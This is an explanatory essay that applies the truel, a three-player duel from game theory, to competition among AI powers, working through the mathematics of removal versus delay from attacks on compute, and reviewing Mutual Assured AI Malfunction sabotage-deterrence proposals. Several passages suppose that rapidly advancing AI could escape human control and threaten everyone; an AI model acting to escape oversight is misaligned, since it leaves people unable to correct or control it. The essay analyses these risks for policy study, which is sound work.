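# What counts as a disabling shot between rival AI powers

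## What is a truel, and what does it assume about a shot?

A truel is a duel among three players, each of whom may shoot at either of the others. Game theorists use it as a small model of contests in which each of three parties wants to be the only survivor. Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019) list applications to politics, war, commercial competition and biology in *Truels and strategies for survival*. The game is best known for the odd result that the least accurate player often has the best chance of winning.

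Competition over artificial intelligence resembles a truel in some ways. A few states and companies are trying to build the most capable AI models of the day, known as the frontier, and each has reasons to want the others slowed or stopped. A shot might be a ban on selling chips to a rival, a job offer to its best researchers, a cyberattack, or a missile aimed at a data center. If one of these could take a rival out of the contest, as a hit does in a truel, it would be a disabling shot, and the truel's lessons about whom to attack and when to hold back might apply. They may not apply if the shot only delays the rival in reaching the same capabilities.

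### The game and its variants

In every version of the truel, a player picks a target and hits it with a fixed probability, called the player's accuracy. In *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, Ferguson follows an old custom and has the players shoot at one another's balloons. Whoever loses a balloon "is out of the game". Archetti (2011), who applies the truel to evolution, notes that a player who is hit quits with a payoff of zero and need not die.

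Versions of the truel differ mainly in who fires when. In a sequential truel, the players take turns in a fixed order. In a random-order truel, chance picks the next shooter from among the survivors. In a simultaneous truel, everyone fires at once. Versions also differ in the number of bullets or rounds and in whether a player may waste a shot by firing into the air.

The puzzle appeared in a 1946 collection by Kinnaird. The economist Martin Shubik posed the random-order version in 1954 and later coined the name "truel". In the 1970s D. Marc Kilgour worked out the equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. Kilgour (1971), in *The simultaneous truel*, found that in many cases the simultaneous game has a single equilibrium, in which the least accurate shooter has the best chance of survival.

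The weakest player can also have the best chance of winning when the players shoot in random order. In *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, Amengual and Toral consider three players with accuracies of 100, 80 and 50 percent. Each does best to aim at the stronger of the two opponents, so both of the others aim at the player who never misses. Their chances of winning are 29.0, 34.8 and 36.2 percent respectively, the reverse of their order of skill.

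Small changes in the rules can change the outcome considerably. If none of the three players ever misses and the game has no last round, nobody wants to be the first to eliminate an opponent, because the survivor will then shoot at whoever fired. Flitney and Abbott, in *Quantum two and three person duels*, describe the result as a stalemate in which everyone lives. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, someone always shoots in equilibrium, as Bossert, Brams and Kilgour (2000) show in *Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels*. They also show that with perfect shots and more than one round, the sequential game leaves one survivor and the simultaneous game leaves none.

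### A worked example

Three players, A, B and C, take turns firing in that order until one remains. A hits with probability 1/3, B hits with probability 2/3, and C never misses. Bullets are unlimited, and anyone may fire into the air. Flitney and Abbott give the answers for A's three possible opening moves, and the derivations are short enough to follow by hand.

It is easiest to begin at the end, with two players left. Neither has any reason to hold fire, so all that matters is accuracy and who shoots first. Write f(x, y) for the chance that the first shooter, with accuracy x, beats an opponent with accuracy y. The first shooter either hits at once, or misses, survives the reply and is back in the same position. Ferguson puts this as

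f(x, y) = x + (1 − x)(1 − y) f(x, y), and therefore f(x, y) = x / (x + y − xy).

If A shoots first against B, A wins with probability (1/3) / (7/9) = 3/7. If B shoots first, B wins with probability (2/3) / (7/9) = 6/7, so A wins with probability 1/7. If A shoots first against C, A gets only one shot and wins with probability 1/3.

When all three are standing and it is B's turn to fire, B has to aim at C. If B does anything else, C shoots B on the next turn and B cannot win. C prefers to shoot B rather than A because it then faces a single shot from A, which it survives two times in three. If C shot A instead, it would face a single shot from B, which it survives one time in three.

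That settles what happens if A wastes the first shot:

- B hits C with probability 2/3. A then opens a duel with B and wins it with probability 3/7.
- B misses with probability 1/3. C removes B, and A has one shot at C, which succeeds with probability 1/3.

A's total is (2/3)(3/7) + (1/3)(1/3) = 2/7 + 1/9 = 25/63. B wins only by hitting C and then surviving the duel with A, which has probability (2/3)(4/7) = 24/63. C wins only if B misses and then A misses, which has probability (1/3)(2/3) = 14/63.

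If A fires at C instead, the shot hits with probability 1/3. B then shoots first in a duel with A, which A wins with probability 1/7. If the shot misses, A's chance of winning is 25/63, the same as after firing into the air. A's overall chance is (1/3)(1/7) + (2/3)(25/63) = 59/189. Firing at B is worse. A hit leaves A alone with C, who shoots next, so A can win only if the shot misses, and A's overall chance is (2/3)(25/63) = 50/189.

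The same arithmetic gives the other players' chances. Over a common denominator:

| A's first shot | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the air | 75/189 (40%) | 72/189 (38%) | 42/189 (22%) |
| At C | 59/189 (31%) | 102/189 (54%) | 28/189 (15%) |
| At B | 50/189 (26%) | 48/189 (25%) | 91/189 (48%) |

When A fires at C, A and C both end up worse off than if A had wasted the shot, and B gains everything they lose.

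A's strength comes from being certain to reach the final duel, even though A is the underdog there against either opponent. Nobody aims at A while a more dangerous player is standing, so A always gets to the last two, whereas B gets there with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. By holding fire until then, A also gets the first shot in the duel. Dorraki and colleagues point out that shooting first can matter more than accuracy, because the opponent's skill has no effect until the opponent has a turn.

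Holding fire works here because B is accurate enough to deal with C, but it is not always right. Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* gives a general condition for when the weakest player should join the attack on the strongest. If C never misses, and A and B have accuracies a and b, the condition reduces to (1 − b)²(1 − a) > b. In the example the left side is 2/27 and the right side is 2/3, so A should wait. The inequality cannot hold once B hits more than about 38 percent of the time, so A may have to help only when B is much weaker than in the example.

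The order of fire also matters. In a random-order truel with the same three players, suppose A and B both aim at C, and C aims at B. Hits on B and C are equally likely, since 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so each of them goes out first half the time. C wins three-quarters of random-order duels against A, and B wins two-thirds. The chances of surviving the truel are therefore 3/8 for C, 1/3 for B and 7/24 for A. C, who never misses, is now the most likely to survive, and A is the least likely. Truels often favor the weakest player, but that result depends on details that a real contest may not share.

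### What the model assumes about a hit

The formulas above vary accuracy, firing order and ammunition, but they keep the effect of a hit fixed. Most of the reasoning in the example depends on that assumption.

A hit disables its target completely, so C goes from perfect accuracy to none in one step. The figure of 3/7 for A's duel with B holds only if C has no capacity left. If a wounded C could still hit its target occasionally, the contest would still have three players and the two-player formula would no longer apply.

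A hit is also permanent. Once C is out, A and B both miss their opening shots with probability 2/9, and their duel can continue for any number of rounds without C returning. B's decision to fire at C also depends on this permanence, because a hit means B never has to face C again. If C could return after a few rounds, B would have used a turn only to delay facing C.

In a truel, everyone sees a hit at once. Flitney and Abbott assume that the players know who has been eliminated but nothing else about one another's strategies. A plans to wait until one opponent remains and then shoot at that one, which requires knowing who it is. If A could not tell whether B had hit C, the best guess would be to fire at B, who is more likely to have survived. That guess is wrong one time in three, and C then shoots A. A's chance of winning drops from 25/63 to (2/3)(3/7) = 18/63.

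The truel assumes that a player who has been hit cannot shoot back. C fires right after B, so a hit by B cancels C's next turn. If C could fire one last shot after being hit, and fired it at B, B's chance of winning would fall from 24/63 to zero, because C never misses. B would then have nothing to gain from the attack that A is waiting for. Nuclear strategists call the ability to answer an attack after absorbing it second-strike capability.

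Finally, the shot leaves the shooter unharmed, so B is as accurate after the exchange with C as before. If the attack halved B's accuracy to 1/3, A would win the duel that follows with probability 3/5, and B's overall chance of winning would fall from 38 to 27 percent. Flitney and Abbott also rule out stray bullets, so a shot can hit only the player at whom the shooter aimed. Misses don't provoke retaliation either. If A fires at C and misses, C still shoots at B, so A's chance of winning is 25/63, the same as after a shot into the air.

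Gunfighters come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Whether an attack on an AI program can meet them depends on the available targets.

### What an AI program consists of

An AI program here means everything a state or company needs to compete at the frontier. Its parts differ in how easily an attacker can reach them and how easily the owner can replace them. The consultancy BCG (2026) counts six inputs: capital, talent, intellectual property, data, energy and computing power. The finished model and the chipmaking industry also belong on the list.

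The whole effort produces a model, whose behavior depends on a very long list of numbers called weights. To train the model, the developer runs it on enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until its output improves. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight." A thief who copies the weights leaves the owner's copy intact, and an attacker who erases one copy achieves little if another is stored in a different building.

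Training a model and running it for users both take computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. The usual unit is one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. In 2026 the largest run for which Epoch AI had a figure was that of xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI also estimated that the compute used to train frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a frontier program whose compute did not grow for a year would end the year training with about a fifth of the compute used at the frontier.

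Data centers are large, conspicuous targets, but no single one holds much of the world's AI compute. One of the biggest, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s by Epoch AI's count. It cost about $35 billion and holds some 3.5 percent of the world total. The companies that train frontier models often do not own the data centers they use. OpenAI rents its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

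Data centers also need so much electricity that it counts as a separate input. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. OpenAI's total grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to an estimated 1.9 gigawatts two years later, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

The chip supply chain consists of the factories, machines, memory and packaging plants that produce chips. An attack on it would leave a rival's existing compute running but stop the rival from expanding or repairing it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. An attacker that also gets its chips from TSMC would therefore damage its own supply by attacking the company, whereas a truel assumes that a shot harms no one but its target.

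Researchers and their methods are harder to locate. The methods include model design, data selection and cleaning, and the many practical tricks that make a large training run succeed. They exist in code, published papers and people's heads, so they can leave with an employee who changes jobs. Some also pass between rivals through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and picks up part of its ability without access to its weights.

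Money pays for all the rest. Annual spending on AI computing infrastructure runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

An attacker may be able to disable an AI program by removing a single input. *The Weakest Link*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's analysis of competition between the United States and China, argues that an AI effort is only as strong as its weakest input, because chips don't run without energy, a model can't learn without data, and without talent nobody can build the system. This argument is sound for an input that falls to zero, but it applies much less to one that falls by a third, because the inputs can partly replace one another. Stanford HAI describes a small model that matched a far larger one through better handling of data, in effect replacing compute with method. A program short of chips can put more effort into methods, and one short of ideas can distill a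 competitor's model, whereas a player in a truel has no comparable way to make up for a loss.

Most writers have the United States and China in mind as the players. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* calls the AI world "currently bipolar", with about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15 percent in China as of May 2025. Formal models of the race, such as the one in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), often have two players as well. The third player in a truel could be a middle power, such as the European Union or one of the Gulf states, or a company, if the leading American developers count as rivals of one another.

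## How can removal be told apart from delay?

The rules of a truel make a hit final, but an attack on an AI program may only delay it. Just after the attack, a program that will recover within a year can look much like one that never will. Judging whether the attack removed the rival or only delayed it therefore requires forecasting how the program will recover and estimating when the contest will end.

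Removal means that the rival cannot compete at the frontier again, or cannot do so before the contest is over. Delay means that the rival reaches the same capabilities later than it would have without the attack. The lag is the length of that delay in months. It compares the program with where it would have been, not with its competitors, so a leader can suffer a three-month lag and still lead.

### Four questions to ask of an attack

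- What share of the program does the attack destroy?
- How fast does that share grow back?
- Can the attacker prevent the regrowth?
- Does the contest end before the program recovers?

The share lost has to be measured against the whole program, since even a large data center may hold only a small part of its compute. Epoch AI's public database *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute. Destroying all 86 would leave more than half of the total running, although a single rival's compute may be more concentrated than the world's.

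To prevent regrowth, the attacker usually has to keep attacking, or maintain a ban or blockade, for as long as the contest lasts. It has to find the replacements, reach them, and withstand the rival's response.

Even if the attacker cannot prevent the rival from rebuilding, an attack may still amount to removal if the contest is decided by who reaches a certain capability first and the delay makes the rival lose. Suppose the rival is on course to reach that capability in 12 months and the attacker in 15. A four-month delay would let the attacker get there first, but a two-month delay would not. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of arguments about sabotaging rival projects to build artificial superintelligence, Delaney sets the threshold for effective sabotage at a six-month delay. That would be more than enough in this example, but too little against a rival with a one-year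 lead.

### How fast compute grows back

Chips are the easiest input to count, so they make a convenient illustration. Suppose a program's compute doubles every T months, and an attack destroys a fraction f of it. The factories survive and new chips keep arriving on the old schedule. If the stock just before the attack is 1, the program would have had 2^(t/T) after t months. It now has

2^(t/T) − f,

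because the attack subtracts f once and changes nothing afterward. The program regains its old stock when this expression equals 1, so

recovery time = T · log₂(1 + f).

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a figure of nine months for T in October 2026. This is the doubling time for the compute in chips sold each quarter, but when growth is steady, total compute doubles at the same rate. In November, Epoch AI published a separate estimate that total capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, which implies a doubling time of 8.7 months. Both figures are for the whole world, and a single program may grow faster or slower.

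If a program's compute doubles every nine months (T = 9) and an attack destroys 90% of it (f = 0.9), recovery takes about eight months. Even if the attack destroyed every chip, recovery would take only nine months, because the program adds as much compute in that time as it had before. Real deliveries are on this scale. In the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped enough of Google's AI chips to match the computing power of 2 million H100s, nearly three times that of the New Carlisle data center.

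Regaining the old stock is not the same as catching up, since the program would have kept growing in the meantime. After t months,

lag = −T · log₂(1 − f · 2^(−t/T)).

Right after the attack, the lag is T · log₂(1/(1 − f)), or about 30 months, so the program has as much compute as it had two and a half years earlier. The lag falls to about 6 months after one year and 2 months after two. By then, the destroyed chips would have made up only a seventh of the program's compute.

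The lag right after the attack overstates how late the program will reach any particular milestone. A training run that needed all the compute available on the day of the attack would come about 8 months late. A run that needed the compute expected a year after the attack would come about 4 months late, and one that needed the compute expected two years after it would come less than 2 months late.

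An attacker can do much better by continuing to attack. If it also destroys 90 percent of every later addition, the program always has a tenth of the compute it would have had, and the lag stays at 30 months. More generally, if the attacker destroys a share g of later additions, the lag moves toward T · log₂(1/(1 − g)), regardless of how much of the original stock the first strike destroyed.

If production stops, the program falls another month behind every month, so the lag grows without limit. A permanent slowdown in growth also makes the lag grow without limit, but more slowly. If the doubling time rose from nine months to 12, the program would fall another three months behind each year.

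The table gives the lag in months for T = 9.

| What the attack does | At once | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys 90% of chips once | 30 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Takes 90% of new chips, spares existing ones | 0 | 10 | 18 | 24 |
| Takes 90% of existing and new chips | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Stops production, spares existing chips | 0 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Destroys 90% of chips and stops production | 30 | 42 | 54 | 66 |

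These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not forecasts. The formula assumes that the program has somewhere to install new chips, but one that has lost its data centers also needs new buildings and power connections, which could slow recovery considerably. On the other hand, the example assumes that the defender does nothing to speed its recovery, while a real one could order more chips or move compute from serving customers to research.

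The results also depend on the doubling time, T, because a strike causes a longer delay when capacity grows more slowly. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. At that rate, a program that lost 90 percent of its chips would regain its old stock in 6.5 months, and its lag after a year would be only 3 months. Growth has since slowed. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 and about 2.5-fold a year from 2024 on, with some evidence of a further slowdown that is not statistically significant. If capacity came to double only every two years, the program would need 22 months to regain its old stock.

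A lag in compute also differs from a lag in capability. Models that a program has already trained still work if copies survive, and research slows by less than compute falls. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a two-country AI race, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. On that assumption, destroying 90 percent of the compute cuts the pace of research by about two-thirds.

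### Stocks, flows and knowledge

The table shows two kinds of damage, to stocks and to flows. The stocks are data center buildings, their power connections and the chips already installed in them, and the flows are chip production, electricity and funding. The harm from an attack on a stock is greatest on the first day and then fades, while the harm from an attack on chip production starts at zero and grows for as long as the attack lasts. After a year in the example, losing 90 percent of new chips has harmed the program more than losing 90 percent of the chips it already had. An attacker that expects the contest to end within months would therefore target the stock, and one with years to spare would do better to target production.

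Some chips are between the factory and the data center at any given time. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes a quarter of a year. A strike on data centers would miss the rest. Because chips already made would still be arriving, the loss of a chip factory might not affect a program for several months.

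The effect of interrupting a flow depends as much on how it resumes as on how long it stops. Suppose production stops for a year. If the factories then pick up where they left off, the program stays a year behind. If they instead return to the output they would have reached without the stoppage, perhaps because construction of new lines continued meanwhile, the lag falls to less than four months after another year.

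Knowledge, which here includes methods and model weights, can be copied and kept in many places at once, so a strike on a data center may destroy none of it. Theft may help the thief catch up, but it doesn't remove the victim from the contest.

Knowledge also spreads from leaders to followers, which helps an attacked program recover. Gan divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, which is what it picks up from the leader. In the model, diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up. In Gan's starting scenario, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped advancing. To fit that scenario, diffusion has to close about 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supply 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start.

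If those figures are right, an attack on a follower's own research would achieve surprisingly little. Suppose the attack ended that research entirely but left diffusion intact, and the leader advanced at a steady speed. The follower would fall from six months behind to about nine (1/0.106), at which point diffusion alone would match the leader's pace and the gap would stop growing.

This probably understates the damage, because a program needs compute to use what it learns, and an attack that took away the compute would slow diffusion too. Nobody has measured the diffusion rate directly. Gan infers it from the six-month and 12-month figures, which are judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Still, if a follower keeps enough compute to learn from the leader, damage to its research alone is unlikely to remove it.

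### Does the contest have a finish line?

A delay can become removal only if the contest ends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. They think the only such goal in AI could be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. If nobody gains such a lead, the losers may eventually catch up.

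The usual argument that the AI race can be won for good is that a lead in AI can compound. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that once AI systems do AI research, the quality of those systems will determine the pace of progress. On this view, whoever gets there first, even by a little, will then improve faster than everyone else until the lead becomes insurmountable, so a delay of a few months at the right moment could make a rival lose the race permanently.

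*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include academics and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, takes this possibility seriously. It describes a loop in which AI systems act as additional researchers and produce better systems, which amount to a still larger research workforce. Software improvements can feed back into the loop almost at once, whereas better hardware has to wait for factories and construction.

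Whether the loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the research workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find, and fades if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A six-month lag would then equal about five years of progress at today's rate.

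Training runs that take three months or more, research tasks that resist automation, and data shortages could all hold back an intelligence explosion, but the need for compute matters most here. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone cannot produce an explosion if useful experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they do, but if so, an attack on compute could slow the loop itself and delay the finish.

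Measuring r more precisely would not settle whether growth will explode. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that, outside the simplest model, returns over a limited period cannot answer this question, because it depends on how returns behave at levels of capability that nobody has reached. A value of r above 1 today is compatible with either an explosion or a burst of progress that peters out.

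Skeptics of a finish line point to how quickly followers have caught up so far. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that AI capabilities spread so fast that performance gaps close within months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. This is good evidence that followers can stay close under present conditions, but weaker evidence about a self-accelerating lead. Developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them, and a leader that expected to win might publish less and guard its models better.

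Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that followers can steal a leader's weights or distill its models, and that current security cannot keep out a determined state. They also question whether a decisive advantage comes from reaching a fixed level of capability. It might instead require a large gap, such as being at level 30 while the rival is at level 15, in which case a one-level lead would not be enough. Delaney agrees that the advantage depends on the gap, and that reaching superintelligence a week early would not by itself bring supremacy, but notes that a small lead could grow quickly once AI research is automated. Even a large software lead might take time to become military power, which also depends on having enough weapons and overcoming nuclear deterrence.

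If a decisive advantage depends on the capability gap between rivals, a persistent lag is far more dangerous to a rival than a brief one. Holding a program 30 months behind its path could open the required gap, while a lag that shrinks to two months probably would not. The timing of the attack also matters, because the same lag leaves a larger capability gap when progress is fast. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, covering the second half of that distance in the last three months. A program that stayed six months behind would be less than halfway there when the leader finished.

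The leader might not win even then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that very fast progress makes humans more likely to lose control of the resulting systems. If that happens, no country wins, even one whose rival was delayed.

A follower can also overtake the leader without finishing first. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader stops improving its models for 36 months under an agreement, while the follower secretly continues and overtakes it. The leader then restarts and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader's compute also keeps growing throughout the pause, which an attacker would try to prevent. If an attack stopped the leader's research for three years but not the growth of its compute, the leader could fall behind for a time and still finish first.

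## What do mutual-malfunction proposals say sabotage would achieve?

An attack that only delays a rival may still be useful as a threat. If a state expects others to sabotage any attempt to pull decisively ahead in AI, it may decide not to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) built a national security strategy around this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which a nuclear attack by either superpower would have provoked devastating retaliation.

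### From fear of a rival to sabotage

Mutual-malfunction proposals start with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) emphasize speed more than any particular weapon. They argue that a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might eventually undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

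If that state kept control of its AI, it could dominate its rivals, and if it lost control, the AI itself might threaten everyone, including the state's allies. Promises of restraint would do little to reassure rivals. Delaney finds it hard to imagine a pledge that would still bind a country once nobody could punish it for breaking its word.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the most plausible route to dominance is fully automated AI research, which they call an "intelligence recursion." It could make a small lead decisive, so rivals would want to act before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that rivals would sabotage the project, and that a state that foresees this will not dare to start one.

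The sabotage could escalate in steps:

- Intelligence agencies spy on the project to learn what the rival is building and where.
- Hackers or insiders covertly degrade a training run.
- Open cyberattacks disrupt data centers or their power supply.
- Kinetic strikes destroy data centers.
- Broader hostilities threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, gives two reasons for escalating one step at a time. The target gets a chance to back down, and the attacker, who can't be sure what will work, finds out whether harsher measures are necessary. Delaney's list of possible attacks also includes assassinations of leading researchers, nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across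 the continental United States. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to choose these severe options than the mild ones.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy, so they present MAIM as the default state of affairs as well as something to strengthen. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that data centers are so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground, that security at most labs is lax, and that the chip supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Developers could fix these weaknesses, but the effort would slow their research. These points make it plausible that a state could damage a rival's project, but they give little indication of how long the damage would last, and even a blocked supply chain would cause only a limited delay.

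Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to stay stable by itself. They want states to tell one another which AI projects they would find intolerable, prepare their means of sabotage, and agree on ways to verify each other's activities. They also want data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could read as a drastic escalation.

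Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent for deliberate vulnerability. The treaty limited missile defenses because they might have undermined nuclear deterrence. Barnett and Scher also note that AI developers would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let rival states spy on the developers and sabotage them.

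### Does MAIM require removing the rival?

Hendrycks and colleagues claim that the threat of sabotage deters a rival, not that sabotage removes it from the contest. They do predict more strongly that states will "disable threatening AI projects," but this refers to projects rather than a country's whole AI program. They explain in an appendix that they are describing deterrence, not advocating attacks. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a companion op-ed in TIME, likewise claims only that the prospect of sabotage may deter states from seeking unilateral power. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM can hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until states can move to a regime with better verification.

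MAIM differs from a truel because every power remains a competitor and can still sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate AI.

Still, the threat can deter only if sabotage would do the rival enough damage. MIRI distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which convinces it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM relies mainly on denial, and MIRI doubts that sabotage would do much to stop a project. Developers watch training runs closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. In the war games Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both countries down but didn't stop them. A handful of games is weak evidence about how real states would act, but the players in these games still raced even though they expected sabotage.

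Sabotage may have to be very reliable to deter a rival from racing. Suppose the rival values stopping at 0, winning at 10, and losing its project to sabotage at −1. If sabotage succeeds with probability q, racing is worth 10(1 − q) − q on average, so the rival does better by stopping only if q is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the attacker also punishes the rival when sabotage succeeds, and this lowers the value of that outcome to −10, the threshold falls to 50 percent. Punishment can make up for unreliable sabotage, but it means attacking more than the AI project, which MIRI considers far more dangerous.

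The calculation also assumes that successful sabotage is permanent. If the rival can rebuild and try again, sabotage that works 90% of the time is more likely than not to fail at least once in seven attempts. Barnett and Scher raise the related possibility that attackers will run out of methods as defenders learn from each attack.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organization RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) object that threatening sabotage might not deter a state even if the sabotage were certain to work. A state that obeys gives up its AI program, and one that defies the threat loses the program to an attack. These outcomes are about equally bad for the state, so it might as well race.

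Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival that races anyway. The rival would have to divert money from research to protecting its project. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack, and if it refused all talks and inspections, other states would have clear evidence of its intentions. They also doubt that any state would keep racing whatever the consequences. Their reply is reasonable, but most of these benefits come from slowing the rival down or learning more about it, and neither would prevent it from building superintelligence.

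### Would a rival see the project in time?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney check whether MAIM has seven features that made nuclear deterrence reliable. They find four missing, including clear red lines and visible attacks, and three uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this is the wrong standard, because MAIM depends on preemption, while MAD depends on retaliation. They argue that a state can sabotage a dangerous project without first having to survive an attack, and that the risk of sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

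This resolves some of the seven points but makes early detection more important. A country relying on MAIM has to recognize a dangerous project before it succeeds, whereas a country with second-strike capability can wait until someone attacks it.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an essay by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that states would often fail to do so. Spies can track chips and data centers, but new algorithms are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a model that cost considerably less to develop than American frontier models. Work on superintelligence may also be spread across many labs and sites, and a state might feed its rivals false information to make its program look less advanced. Wildeford and Delaney add that even when outsiders can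 see a project, they may misjudge how dangerous it is.

Attacking needlessly and failing to attack in time could both be disastrous. In Arnold's examples, the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and attack a project that doesn't exist, or it might overlook a new model design and let China reach superintelligence first. A government that thinks missing a real project would be fatal has a reason to attack on thin evidence. Its rival, knowing this, has a reason to attack even earlier. More spying might not reduce this pressure, because the same access that lets a state monitor a project may let it steal the results.

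Inspections could help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat carries little weight unless the state making it can detect dangerous projects, which is what the inspections are for. A state could avoid this problem by threatening targets it can already see, but that would again mean attacking more than dangerous AI projects.

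Barnett and Scher state the requirement in terms of breakout time, which is how long a country would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. Rivals must be able to detect the attempt and respond within that time. Monitoring would help them detect it sooner, and countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But if AI systems could already automate AI research, breakout might be quick even with little compute, and countries might have to delete those systems and prove it.

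Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could cause a war, but they argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Whether MAIM makes things safer therefore depends on what states would do without it. Talks, inspections and agreed limits should reduce the danger if states would prepare to attack one another's AI projects anyway, but MAIM could create a new danger if they would not. Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, thinks the evidence for now suggests that they would not, as he writes in his 2026 essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

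### How much progress is too much?

Even a state that could see all of a rival's AI work would need to know when to act. AI research becomes automated gradually, with no distinct event like a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks has suggested, as an example, a red line at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI thinks this is too late, because a developer that crossed the line might soon gain a decisive advantage. An earlier line is hard to draw because general improvements in AI also make it better at AI research, developers can't predict precisely what a new model will be able to do, and a model can gain abilities after its initial training. A line early enough to be safe could therefore rule out much ordinary progress.

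Hendrycks and Khoja respond that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney similarly argues that Russia flies more cautiously near NATO territory than it would if incursions went unpunished, although nobody has announced exactly what would get a plane shot down. States could also make their limits clearer through talks, and if talks failed, a small act of sabotage could serve as a warning.

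These examples show that vague threats can work, but a blackout or an aircraft in the wrong airspace is much easier to recognize than the point at which AI research no longer needs people. MIRI would rather limit advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders can monitor. That would make the limit easier to enforce but would delay some of AI's benefits.

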